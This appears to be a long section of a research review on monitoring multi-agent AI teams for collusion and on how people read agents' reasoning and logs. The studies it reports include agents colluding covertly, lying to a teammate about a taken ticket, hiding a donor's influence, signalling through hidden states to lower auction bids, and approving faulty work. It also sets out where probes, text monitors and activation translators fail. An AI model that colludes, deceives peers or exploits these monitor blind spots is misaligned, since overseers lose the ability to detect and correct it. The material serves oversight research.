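Mohsin and Rahman define the detection task for a committee that holds four rounds of public discussion and then votes between two options, only one of which the evidence supports. In some committees, a hidden set of members C starts working for the other option in round r₀. After each round, the monitor has to decide between two hypotheses and name the members it suspects:

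H₀: C is empty, and H₁: some group C has been colluding since some round r₀.

The colluders always aim for the unsupported option, so the monitor only has to identify who is colluding and when they started. In an open-ended project, it would also have to work out what they were aiming for.

Besides ordinary committees, Mohsin and Rahman include in H₀ honest agents that coordinate in private, agents that refuse an invitation to collude, agents that openly prefer the unsupported option, and committees under open pressure to cut costs. A monitor needs to tell these cases apart from collusion, because members of any good team talk in private, agree with each other and push a shared plan.

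Researchers usually report a monitor's AUROC, which is the chance that it gives a higher score to a random colluding group than to a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A monitor with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms. If one group in a thousand colludes, and a monitor catches 86% of those groups while flagging 1% of honest ones, it would raise 86 correct alarms and 999 false ones among 100,000 groups. Mohsin and Rahman therefore report mainly the share of collusion attempts that a monitor catches when it flags at most 1% of honest groups.

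### Judging a group by its messages and results

An overseer who knows what a good result looks like can use the actual result as evidence of what the agents are doing. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tests this on tasks such as assigning software tickets, transferring hospital patients and scheduling meetings, where a program can calculate the reward for any set of choices. Its measures use regret, the difference between the reward the agents could have earned and what they did earn.

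Suppose agents A, B and C each choose one of four tickets. The table shows what each would earn for the team. An agent earns nothing if it chooses a ticket that another agent already has.

| | Ticket 1 | Ticket 2 | Ticket 3 | Ticket 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 10 | 2 | 1 |

The best plan gives ticket 1 to A, ticket 3 to B and ticket 2 to C, for a total of 22. Suppose A and B agree in private to put their own interests first. A takes ticket 2, B takes ticket 3, and B falsely tells C that ticket 1 is already taken. C settles for ticket 4. The total falls to 7 + 6 + 1 = 14, so the overall regret is 8.

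An agent's own regret is what it could have gained by changing only its own choice. For A and B this is zero. C could have taken ticket 1 and earned 4 instead of 1, so its regret is 3. Nakamura and colleagues define the coalition advantage as

average regret of the other agents − average regret of the coalition,

which here is 3 − 0 = 3. This leaves out C's loss of ticket 2, because C couldn't have got it back alone. If B had told the truth, C would have taken ticket 1 and the coalition advantage would have been zero, even though A still had the ticket that C should have done.

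In their main experiment, Nakamura and colleagues opened a private channel between two agents but didn't tell them to collude. They tested 19 models and compared the results with teams that had only a public channel. The pair's advantage rose for 11 models. A judge based on GPT-5.4 rated the messages for collusion from 0 to 5, and its rating rose by at least a point for only 2 models. When the researchers told the pair to maximise their joint reward, each measure rose for 15 models.

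Nakamura and colleagues call the first result unprompted collusion, a term that seems too strong. Even if the private channel had no effect, the advantage would be above zero for 11 or more of 19 models about a third of the time by chance. The pair also had an extra chance to talk, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't separate its effect from that of secrecy. In one private message they quote, an agent claims a task and suggests that the two avoid duplicating work, which most overseers would want.

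Comparing messages with actions is more useful. Some agents planned in their messages to favour themselves but then made ordinary choices, so a monitor that read only messages would have overestimated the harm. Total performance can also look normal while a coalition benefits its own members. In the hospital task, coalitions that included the agent in charge of shared resources kept their own regret low, while overall regret stayed between 0.04 and 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the same as for honest teams.

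These measures require a known objective and a known coalition. An overseer who didn't know which agents were in the coalition could calculate the advantage of every pair, but a hundred agents form 4,950 pairs, and some would do unusually well by luck.

### Combining activations from several agents

Few real tasks have a table of rewards, and their results arrive late. Rose and colleagues instead examine the agents' activations while the agents write. Their benchmark, NARCBench, starts with 50 committee cases. In one, a hospital committee must choose which of two patients gets a liver. Two of its four members are instructed to favour the patient preferred by a major donor and to avoid mentioning the donor. These two agree on an approach in private before the public discussion.

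Rose and colleagues trained a probe on runs in which both colluders followed their instructions. The probe scores how closely an agent's activations resemble a colluder's. They then tried several ways to combine the four scores. The simplest takes the highest score, and another subtracts the average of the bottom two from the average of the top two. The scores below are invented to show the difference.

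| Situation | Four agents' scores | Highest | Top two minus bottom two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two colluders | 2.0, 1.8, 0.1, −0.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| One unusual but honest agent | 2.0, 0.2, 0.1, −0.1 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| A topic that raises every score | 2.0, 1.9, 1.8, 1.7 | 2.0 | 0.2 |

The subtraction separates these cases better, but it assumes exactly two colluders. Mohsin and Rahman adapt a statistic that doesn't need the number:

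S(C) = (average score in C − average score outside C) / √(1/|C| + 1/|rest|),

where |C| and |rest| are the numbers of agents inside and outside the suspected group. In the first row of the table, S is 1.2 for the top agent alone, 1.9 for the top two and 1.2 for the top three, so the monitor names the pair. For each group size, the best candidates are always the highest-scoring agents. A hundred agents therefore require only 99 comparisons.

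Rose and colleagues tested their probes on four models. On committee cases from subjects left out of training, at least one way of combining scores reached an AUROC of 1.00 with every model. On six other kinds of work, including code review and news writing, the best method for each model scored between 0.72 and 0.93. On a blackjack task, in which one agent covertly told another how to bet, the best scores were 0.99 and 1.00. The best method varied by model, and an overseer would have to choose one without knowing the answers.

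Detection was weaker at strict thresholds. With Llama-3.1-70B, the best method caught only 38% of collusion in the six other kinds of work at a 1% false-alarm rate. Collusion was also harder to detect in larger groups. With Qwen3-32B, the highest-score method scored 0.84 on these six kinds of work when two of four agents colluded, but only 0.51 when two of eight did.

Watching a group for longer could help detection. Rose and colleagues describe a running total that starts at 1 and is multiplied after each round by a number whose average is at most 1 if the agents are honest. If the monitor raises an alarm when the total reaches 1/α, the chance that it ever raises a false alarm is at most α. To limit that chance to 1%, the threshold is 100, which the total would pass after doubling seven times. They haven't yet tested this on agents.

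### Why the probes looked better than they were

Mohsin and Rahman argue that much of the success of collusion probes comes from how researchers tested them. They reused the 50 committee cases with Qwen3-14B and collected 1,900 honest episodes and 1,000 collusion attempts, of which 412 succeeded.

In the first test, the monitor could see the vote. Successful colluders vote for the unsupported option by definition, so a rule that only looks for such a vote has an AUROC of 0.990. A monitor could use the same shortcut on NARCBench's committee cases, because it scores them after the vote. The rule can't be used before the vote. Two language models that judged the public discussion each had an AUROC of 0.97 after the vote and 0.67 before it.

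A more serious problem is that every colluder in the earlier tests had been told to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could do well just by detecting the instruction. Mohsin and Rahman gave some agents the same instruction, plus a note saying that the agents had decided to refuse. A probe trained with Rose and colleagues' method couldn't distinguish colluders from refusers, with an AUROC of 0.46. Mohsin and Rahman also rebuilt AcMAS, a published detector that flags agents whose activations differ from normal. It flagged 88% of colluders, 85% of refusers and 76% of agents that coordinated in private for honest reasons.

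With refusers and honest coordinators added to its training examples, the new probe caught 86% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. But most of its success came from recognising the instruction and the private messages in the context. When Mohsin and Rahman removed these and ran the same public messages through the model again, the AUROC for colluders against refusers fell from 1.00 to 0.61. In repeat tests with two other models and a code-review task, the AUROC fell to between 0.75 and 0.80, so some of the signal remained.

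The probe also flagged 59% of groups whose members had the instruction but never acted on it. It usually first flagged a group in the round when the instruction arrived, so the flag marked the instruction's arrival rather than any decision to follow it.

Comparisons with text monitors can also mislead. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued for the unsupported option in public before the vote. Mohsin and Rahman built a monitor with access to every member's public position in every round, and it caught only 5% of attempts. Text monitors therefore do poorly mainly because the public record contains too little evidence of collusion, rather than because they read it badly. Most of the attempts without public argument failed, but an overseer would still want to know about them.

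To look for the decision itself, Mohsin and Rahman invited agents to collude and let them choose. They trained a probe to separate the agents that joined from those that refused, and it reached an AUROC of 0.98 on new cases. On the original colluders and refusers, with the instruction removed, it scored 0.73. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught 45% of attempts, and honest coordinators set off its worst false alarms. Training it on more examples didn't help.

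They also trained the colluders' aim into some agents' weights, so that no instruction mentioned it. At its old threshold, the 86% probe flagged every group with such agents, but also 21% to 28% of comparable honest groups. The probe trained on decisions had no false alarms but caught only 14%. The test covered ten cases, and the probes may have picked up some other trace of the training. Still, the result suggests that probes could be useful when an overseer can't see what has influenced an agent, such as a malicious document or a flaw in its training.

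### Delivering, replacing or blocking a private state

The agents in these committees communicated in words. When agents exchange hidden states instead, the public record may contain only their actions. *Beyond the Transcript* (Kaur, Chari and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this case called Verifiable Latent Alignments. It stores each transmitted state with an identifier that links it to the receiver's next public action. The monitor then compares what the receiver does when the original state arrives, when an ordinary state from the same partner replaces it, and when the program blocks it. If a harmful action occurs only when the suspicious state arrives, that state probably caused it.

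Kaur and colleagues tested the method on auctions in which a cartel tries to keep bids low. Let p be the receiver's probabilities for each bid with the state, and q its probabilities in the comparison run, preferably the one with the state blocked. The influence score is

max(0, average bid under q − average bid under p) + 5 × Σ p log(p/q).

The first part measures how far the state lowers the average bid, and the second measures any change in the probabilities of the bids. Suppose the possible bids are 10, 20 and 30. With the state blocked, their probabilities are 20%, 30% and 50%, and the average bid is 23. With the state delivered, they are 70%, 20% and 10%, and the average is 14. The first part is 9 and the second is about 3.2, so the score is about 12.2.

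The full monitor also checks whether a state looks unusual and whether it activates rare internal features. Its AUROC averaged 0.993 when the sender and receiver came from the same model family and 0.854 when they didn't, though these averages include collusion in public text. In larger auctions, where Kaur and colleagues tested only collusion through hidden states, the influence score alone reached 1.00 in every setting, while the check for unusual states alone scored between 0.50 and 0.67. The influence score therefore accounted for nearly all of the success.

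The test was easy. Kaur and colleagues prepared a fixed state that encourages low bids, told the receiver that a private state would follow and that it should infer the strategic intent, and knew which bids would be harmful. In ordinary teamwork, a useful message also changes what the receiver does, so a large change shows only that the message mattered. The setup also kept the reported workload low. With 100 bidders, 20 of them in the cartel, there are 9,900 possible sender-receiver pairs, but the monitor checked only the cartel's 20 scheduled transfers. If honest agents also exchanged states, the monitor would have to check theirs as well.

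### Marking a cache and translating activations

An overseer who stores a transmitted cache needs to know that nobody altered it on the way. Beheshti and Xu (2026), in *KVMARK*, add a hidden mark that a verifier can check. A secret key selects 16 of the 128 numbers in each stored key and value. The sender adds or subtracts a small amount α from each, following a secret pattern of signs σ. The verifier multiplies the received numbers v + ασ by the same signs and averages them. Since σ² = 1,

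average of σ(v + ασ) = average of σv + α.

The signs are effectively random, so the first term is close to zero and α remains. With the wrong key, the whole average is close to zero.

In 1,500 transfers among agents running Qwen3-4B, scores based on this average were at least 0.291 with the right key and at most 0.007 with a wrong one. Accuracy on school maths was 92.4% with the mark and 92.0% without it. When the key also depended on the question, the verifier rejected 99.8% of caches that an attacker had copied from an earlier question.

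In another test, Beheshti and Xu altered the stored values in 17 of 36 layers. By comparing each layer's score with its usual level, they identified all 17 without a false alarm. The overall score averages the marks on keys and values, and the keys were intact, so it would have stayed above 0.2 and not triggered the alarm, which requires a score below 0.01.

A valid mark does not show what a cache means, and a colluding agent can mark its own messages correctly. To find out what a state means, researchers have built tools that translate activations into words. A natural language autoencoder consists of two models trained together. One writes a short English description of an activation h, and the other reconstructs the activation from that description as h′. Training minimises 1 − cos(h, h′), which is zero when h and h′ point in the same direction.

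*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a truthful description. Suppose the first model wrote "taken" whenever the hall was free and "free" whenever it was taken, and the second model had learned the same code. The reconstruction would be as good as before, but the overseer would be wrong every time.

Denamganaï then tested how well such descriptions help a monitor tell a true account of a conversation from false ones that change one or two details. Scores run from 0% for guessing to 100% for perfect accuracy, so if guessing were right 25% of the time, a score of 12% would mean 34% accuracy. A language model that read the descriptions scored 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B. It scored 92% to 100% when it read the conversation itself. The descriptions were much better for identifying which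 conversation an activation came from, so they seem to convey the topic but lose the details.

Other translation tools did little better. The gain was 19% with an Activation Oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations, and at most 7% with the logit lens, which converts an activation directly into likely next words. Denamganaï also looked at cases where a hint in the prompt had changed a model's answer. The hint's influence could not be determined from the conversation alone. A simple probe could detect it in the activation, but the autoencoder's descriptions never mentioned the hint.

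These results suggest that an overseer shouldn't rely on such translations alone. Translating a cache would be even harder, because Denamganaï's tools each described an activation from one layer at one token, while a 500-token cache from Qwen3-8B stores keys and values for 18,000 combinations of layer and token.

### What messages, traces and activations add

The different kinds of record in Mohsin and Rahman's experiments can be compared directly because they all come from the same 1,000 attempts and stop before the vote.

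| What the monitor reads | Attempts caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|
| Public messages, with a word-count classifier | 20% |
| Public messages, with the better of two language models | 25% |
| Instructions and private messages, with a word-count classifier | 49% |
| Activations, with Rose and colleagues' method | 6% |
| Activations, with a probe trained on choices to join or refuse | 45% |
| Activations, with a probe trained on refusers and honest coordinators | 86% |

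Activations gave the best result, but mainly because they contain traces of an instruction that the public messages leave out. An overseer who can read the instructions doesn't need a probe to find them. Activations are more valuable when agents hide information in ordinary-looking messages. In Rose and colleagues' blackjack task, Claude Sonnet caught only 11 of 20 colluding runs from the text, even after seeing examples of the data used to train the probes. For checking what agents said to each other, Denamganaï's results strongly support using the messages themselves.

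None of these experiments tested private reasoning traces as a separate record. Mohsin and Rahman's agents ran with reasoning switched off. The closest evidence is from Rose and colleagues, whose experiment had two agents check each other's work, but a software fault stopped the agents from sending enough of it. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent approved the other's work anyway. Claude Sonnet 5 read the agents' justifications and later reflections and found reasoning about collusion in only 2 of those rounds. Probes trained on instructed collusion scored between 0.49 and 0.73. Rose and colleagues don't know whether the agents were colluding or just judging badly. If they were judging badly, their traces would have contained no plan to collude.

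Rose and colleagues copied this set-up from Shi and colleagues, and Mohsin and Rahman tested their own monitors on episodes that Shi and colleagues had released. Mohsin and Rahman's probe was no better than chance, but a simple word-count classifier reached an AUROC of 0.89 because the agents discussed their collusion openly in the channel. The two sets of runs differ, so the results don't show that messages are always more revealing than justifications. But an overseer who kept only the activations of the openly colluding agents would have missed what they said to each other.

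## Studies of people who read agents' reasoning

Automated monitors can do much of the reading, but a person still has to decide whether an alarm is justified and what to change after a failure. More reasoning gives that person more evidence, but also more text where they could miss a mistake. Studies of human readers have mostly used a single explanation, a short chat or one team's log.

### Planted errors in an explanation

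In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested whether people notice faulty reasoning. They recruited 800 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person saw one social situation, described in words and a picture, along with a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable and its step-by-step reasoning. Some explanations were sound. In the rest, the researchers had left out a necessary step, added a contradiction or invented a detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

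| Explanation | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

These detection rates are too high, because some people also reported errors in sound explanations. If 15.5% of people would have reported an error whatever they read, only about 28% of the others noticed a missing step ((39.4 − 15.5) / (100 − 15.5)). The same calculation gives 63% for contradictions.

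People who missed a planted error gave average ratings of 4.08 for agreement and 3.12 for trust, close to the ratings for sound explanations. Those who reported an error gave 3.30 and 1.99. Noticing the error may have lowered their trust, but people who disliked the verdict may also have looked harder for a fault. Confident phrases such as "it is evident that" made people less likely to report errors (40.5% of the time, compared with 50.4% for hedged wording) but barely changed their agreement or trust.

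Missing steps matter most for groups of agents. Agents in the hidden-profile experiments failed mainly by leaving out facts, and the medical traces in Bürger and colleagues' experiments left out the influence of the patient's sex. Park and colleagues found that omissions were also the most common error in unaltered explanations from six models. The same models, used as checkers, caught only 30% to 68% of planted omissions. Prompting a checker to look for missing steps raised detection to 90%, but the checker also flagged half of the sound explanations.

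Readers may have thought some missing steps were too obvious to state, and moral questions often have no agreed answer. Every participant saw an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether people would have judged better or worse if they had seen only the verdict.

### Several agents that agree or disagree

A person who reads a group's discussion also sees who agrees with whom. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, had 127 people in Britain and the United States discuss questions with three GPT-4o agents. Each discussion had four rounds, and participants repeatedly reported their opinion and their confidence in it. The researchers assigned the agents' positions in one of three ways:

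| Arrangement | Agents opposing the participant in rounds 1 to 4 | Total over four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 12 |
| Diffusion | 1, 1, 2, 3 | 7 |
| Minority | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 |

On factual claims, participants changed their opinions fastest and most when all three agents opposed them, and least when only one did. Confidence rose early in the majority arrangement. It rose later in the diffusion arrangement, but ended higher than in the minority arrangement. The differences were smaller and less consistent for questions of value.

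Lee and Lee conclude that agreement among agents influences people independently of what the agents say. The evidence for this is incomplete, because people who faced a majority probably also read more opposing arguments, as the totals in the table suggest. The study also did not measure whether people's opinions became more accurate, only how far they moved.

In their written comments, participants described three reactions. Some became more convinced of their original view, either because they had checked the agents' claims or because the agents sounded scripted and seemed to be pressuring them. Others moved towards the agents' view, especially if they had been unsure at first and found the new information credible. A third group wavered, accepting some of the content but doubting how the discussion worked.

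The paths depended partly on how people interpreted the agents' behaviour. Some dismissed the agents that supported them as "yes-men" and saw the lone dissenter as more independent. When agents changed sides without giving a reason, some people became more confident because agreement seemed to be growing. Others suspected that the agents were following the crowd or that someone had orchestrated the change, and became more resistant.

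Lee and Lee suggest showing a short note on why each agent changed its position, and showing whether the agents share tools, memory or sources. The second is easier to do reliably, because a program can record what each agent had access to, while an agent's explanation of why it changed may leave out its peers' influence.

### What developers read and what they skip

Developers who use software agents at work decide for themselves how much to read. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 of them in July and August 2025. Most used agents every day, and 12 worked at the same large technology company.

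They did much of their oversight before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, listed forbidden actions, agreed on a plan with the agent and divided the work into small pieces. They rarely watched the agent work, and most never made a point of reading its reasoning. When they did look, they usually skimmed. A few noticed trouble through indirect signs, such as an unusually long run.

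The developers did most of their checking afterwards, and were more careful when more was at stake. One who worked on a large existing system read and approved every line of code, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype. Agents produced a lot of code, which developers found harder to follow than their own. Each time an agent fixed something, developers felt they had to review the whole result again, because the fix might have changed other parts.

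Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four shortcuts that developers used in these reviews:

- They checked the agent's plan and assumed that the agent had followed it. One said of the steps themselves, "I don't care what it does in between."
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, although several pointed out that this depends on the quality of the tests.
- They skimmed the output, the agent's explanations and its summary of changes for anything that looked wrong.
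- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know, such as an unfamiliar programming library.

One developer gave the same prompt to two different agents and felt more confident when their answers were similar, although different agents can share a misconception.

The first and third shortcuts rely on rationales, and a group of agents gives an overseer more of them. The second relies on results, so it can catch an error that no trace mentions, but only if somebody has written a test that detects it.

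These developers had good reason to skip the traces, because they mostly gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. Dhanorkar and colleagues call for research on longer and more complex tasks, where waiting until the end to find a mistake wastes more time. The sample of heavy users at well-funded companies is also weak evidence about overseers with less technical knowledge.

### Finding the agent and the step that caused a failure

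In failure attribution, an overseer looks for the agent and the step that caused a team to fail. In *DeFA*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) look for the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. In one of their examples, a team has to count the films that two rankings share. One agent retrieves a table at step 12. At step 16, another agent overlooks *Demon Slayer* when it compares the rankings, and at step 19 the team answers five instead of six. An overseer can find the error only by checking step 16 against the table.

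Definitions of the responsible step differ. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for the point at which failure became inevitable. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent accepts it. Chen and colleagues would blame the checker, but under Deng and colleagues' definition, the agent that invented the fact is responsible.

Experts often disagree even when they have the same instructions. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experienced specialists marked every step they thought had contributed to a failure in 289 logs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. These figures imply that when one expert marked a step, a given colleague had also marked it about 48% of the time. Some disagreements were about strategy.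 For example, one expert might expect a team of agents to search the web first, while another would accept writing code first.

Chen and colleagues asked experts to name a single agent and step as the cause of each of 220 failures. Before the experts discussed uncertain cases, their agreement was 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. None of these studies tested people on failures with a known cause, so there is no human accuracy figure to compare with the models' scores.

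Studies of models usually start with Who&When, a 2025 dataset of 184 failures in which experts marked one agent and one step in each. The table shows how often GLM-5.2, a recent model, matched the experts' labels in tests that Deng and colleagues published in October 2026.

| Method | Right agent | Exact step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the whole log at once | 62.5% | 17.9% | 68.5% |
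| Judge one step at a time | 46.7% | 27.2% | 60.9% |
| Repeatedly choose the half with the error | 54.9% | 31.5% | 60.9% |
| DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% | 71.7% |

DeFA first maps which steps used the results of earlier ones. It then lists suspicious steps, traces where their errors came from and what they affected, and has the model choose among them. This greatly increases how often the model picks the exact step marked as the error, but barely changes how often it picks a step within three of it. Even the simplest method could therefore direct a person to a seven-step stretch containing the marked error about two times in three. Because the experts disagree, some of the models' "wrong" answers may also be defensible.

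Another way to get reliable labels is to cause failures deliberately. *Who&When Pro* (2026) replays successful runs up to a chosen step and then introduces an error, which gives 12,326 failures with a known origin. On 300 of these, Deng and colleagues found the exact step 80.3% of the time with the same model. But Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that introduced errors can be easy to spot for the wrong reasons. For one system in this dataset, the recorded reasoning stopped right after the error in 310 of 311 runs, so a program could find the error without reading the text. In a different benchmark with both introduced and natural errors, a simple word-based classifier found 65.7% of the introduced errors but only 20.0% of the natural ones.

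### Does a fuller record help?

Models are better at finding the cause of a failure when they see more than the agents' outputs. Chen and colleagues compared a log of the outputs with a full record that also included what each agent had read, the agents' instructions and the design of the system. With the full record, their main method named the right agent 66% of the time instead of 54%, and the right step 30% of the time instead of 17%. It named the right step 33% of the time when it could also rerun the team from a suspected step. They also judged that developers could not reliably find the cause of at least 21% of the Who&When failures from outputs alone.

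Xu and Gao tested how much an agent's recorded reasoning helps models find the faulty step in a run. With the reasoning, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 found the faulty step in 56% to 59% of runs from the system whose reasoning stopped after the error. Without it, their accuracy fell by 42 to 46 percentage points. Adding more reasoning after the error lowered accuracy by at most 9 points for the two models tested this way, so they weren't simply looking for where the reasoning stopped. However, the errors in these runs showed up mainly in the reasoning, so removing it took away most of the evidence. The reasoning would help less with an error that is visible in an agent's actions.

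People might gain less than models from the same records because they get tired and start to skim, whereas a model can easily compare every step with every other.

### How long one team's record takes to read

Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, give the length of two logs from Magentic-One, a Microsoft team of five agents that searches the web, reads files and writes code. The team wrote 71 messages, or 6,368 words, to answer a question about baseball, and 90 messages, or 7,230 words, to answer one about the birthplaces of US presidents. At an assumed speed of 250 words a minute, reading each log once takes

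6,368 / 250 ≈ 25 minutes and 7,230 / 250 ≈ 29 minutes.

That speed suits ordinary prose. At 100 words a minute, which may be more realistic for code and web page text, the logs would take 64 and 72 minutes to read.

Looking for a mistake also takes longer than reading. The experts recruited by In and colleagues spent an average of 31 minutes on Magentic-One logs with 33 steps, or about 56 seconds a step, including the time to write down their reasons. If a message takes as long as a step, the two longer logs would take 67 and 85 minutes. The questions in those two logs were from the easiest level of their benchmark, and the team got both wrong.

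If each of the five agents also wrote one full reasoning trace of 8,000 tokens, the overseer would need another two hours at the faster reading speed. Even at half an hour each, the 1,300 transcripts that investigators read after the July 2026 incident would take 650 hours.

### Tools for inspecting and editing a conversation

The developers Epperson and colleagues interviewed usually saved all the messages from a team of agents to one long text file and read it afterwards. The researchers built AGDebugger to replace this. It displays the messages with an overview of the conversation, and lets a person pause the team, edit an earlier message and run the team again from there. It can do this because it saves each agent's state before every message.

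Fourteen people used the tool to diagnose failures and then tried to steer the agents to the right answer. They mostly made instructions more detailed, simplified the agents' tasks or changed the plan. Editing a message lets an overseer test a suspicion instead of relying on the agents' explanations. If correcting the hall agent's message changes the date the team books, that message probably mattered. But a team can also behave differently when rerun from the same point without an edit, and Epperson and colleagues list how to judge whether an edit had any effect as an unsolved problem. Comparing several runs with and without the edit would give a better answer but take more time.

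Other tools are meant to reduce the amount of reading. *InconLens* (2026) compares repeated runs of the same team, because the five developers consulted for its design wanted an overview before they opened detailed logs. *DiLLS* (2026) organises a run into three layers. The top layer shows the team's plans and where they stalled, the middle shows the operations within each part of a plan, and the bottom contains the original log. Some summaries come from asking the agents to assess their own progress. These summaries are rationales and can omit the decisive step, and a reader who looks only at the top layer may never notice the omission.

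In the evaluation of *DiLLS*, 12 developers diagnosed failures with both the layered view and a plain chronological log. Both versions gave access to the log, so the comparison tests how a record is presented, not how much of the agents' reasoning it includes. None of these studies compares people who can read the traces that agents share with people who can't. The closest evidence comes from models that read fuller logs, and from people who read single explanations written by GPT-4V or chatted with GPT-4o agents. Newer models may explain themselves more clearly, or make mistakes that are harder to see. A comparison using human overseers would need to limit their time, because real overseers can't read everything.

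## What agent teams in use pass to one another and record

How much time an overseer has to read matters only if there are records to read. In a commercial product, the developer decides what agents pass to each other and what the customer can save. The other agents and the customer usually don't receive an agent's reasoning traces.

### A lead agent and its sub-agents

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) describes a search feature of its Claude models. A lead agent plans the work and saves the plan in an external memory, because the program cuts off the agent's context beyond 200,000 tokens. It then starts sub-agents, often three to five, which search at the same time. Each sub-agent reasons privately about its search results and sends its findings to the lead agent. Another agent adds citations to the finished report.

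The lead agent gives each sub-agent an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and limits on its task. Early versions used short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One sub-agent then studied the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. They couldn't coordinate to prevent this because sub-agents in this design don't communicate.

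Sub-agents send the lead condensed findings without the traces behind them, so that the team can read far more than fits in one context. On an internal test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as sub-agents scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone. But Anthropic estimates that teams use about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, while single agents use about 4 times as many. On a separate browsing test, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in scores. The improvement is therefore weak evidence about the value of sharing reasoning.

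Findings can lose detail each time an agent summarises them. Anthropic suggests that sub-agents save code, reports and data in files and send the lead agent only a short reference to them. In the lecture problem, the hall agent would save its list of free days, and the coordinator could open the list instead of relying on "the 4th". An overseer could open it too. To protect users' privacy, Anthropic's engineers monitor patterns in the agents' decisions and interactions without reading individual conversations. Such monitoring might show that a sub-agent kept searching after it had enough information, but not what it had misunderstood.

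### Mailboxes, task lists and shared documents

Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes an experimental feature of the company's programming tool that lets all the agents in a team message each other. A new teammate loads the project's standing instructions and a prompt from the lead, but not the lead's conversation with the user, so it won't know about a constraint the user mentioned there unless the lead repeats it. The agents claim work from a shared task list and write messages to each other's mailbox files. When a teammate stops, the program sends its final answer to the lead.

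The user can open any teammate's transcript, which is more than the other agents receive. When the session ends, the program deletes the mailbox directory but keeps the task list and transcripts on the user's computer for a period the user can set. An overseer who wants to know who told whom what would therefore probably have to piece it together from several transcripts.

The program labels each message as coming from another Claude session, so an agent can't pass off its own approval as the user's. In one mode, a classifier also reads every message and can block it before delivery. But when a teammate in planning mode sends its plan to the lead for approval, the program approves it at once without the lead reviewing it. An overseer who found this approval in a log could easily think the lead had reviewed the plan, much as the agents in the lecture example took "agreed" to mean that someone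 had checked the hall.

Other teams use the same tools as people. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* recommends making new channels public within a company by default, and recording decisions in channels, documents and meeting notes where agents can find them. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* follows the AI Village, an experiment in which different agents pursue a shared goal through group chat, email and Google Docs. People can read such records without special software, but the records contain an agent's private reasoning only if the agent writes it there.

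### Why raw traces stay with the developer

OpenAI doesn't expose its hosted models' raw reasoning, according to its developer guide *Reasoning models*. A customer can request a summary and see how many tokens the model used. In the guide's example, reasoning accounts for 1,024 of 1,186 output tokens, so the customer can read only 14% of the output they pay for. The guide covers GPT-5.5, and Vercel, which resells access to models, lists the same summary option for GPT-6 Astra.

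According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while Claude 4 models return a summary. Anthropic's *Thinking* adds that a different model writes the summary, and that newer models omit it unless the customer asks for it. A monitor that reads summaries can therefore miss a detail either because the agent left it out of its trace or because the summariser dropped it.

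A model still needs its earlier reasoning when it continues after using a tool, so both companies can send the customer's program an encrypted copy of that reasoning, which the program returns with the next request. In *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, McCanna looked for Claude's reasoning in saved session logs and found a 600-character signature with no text.

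On its newest models, Anthropic ties each of these encrypted copies to the conversation that came before it, so a program can't simply paste one agent's reasoning into another agent's context. A customer can still switch models within an unchanged conversation. On Anthropic's own platform, Claude Fable 5.2 can read reasoning from Claude Opus 5.5, but not the reverse. After a switch from Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2, the new model builds on a trace that the customer has never seen.

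A coordinator could instead ask a sub-agent to write out its private reasoning in its reply. Anthropic warns that several recent models may refuse such requests, and has a refusal category called "reasoning_extraction".

The companies give only brief reasons for keeping traces secret. Anthropic refers to "preventing misuse", and OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* cites safety. Neither explanation mentions competitors, but stopping them from training on the traces is probably part of the motive. Li and Goyal's experiments showed that a developer can train small models directly on the traces of larger ones. Secrecy may also help monitoring. If customers could read every trace, the developer would be under pressure to make the traces presentable, and training a model to do that can teach it to hide what it is doing.

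Customers who run an open-weight model themselves can get its full reasoning trace. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how programs that serve its open-weight models can return the trace. It also tells developers to remove old reasoning from the context once the model has given a final answer, so anyone who wants a complete record has to save the traces separately.

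### One customer and several companies' agents

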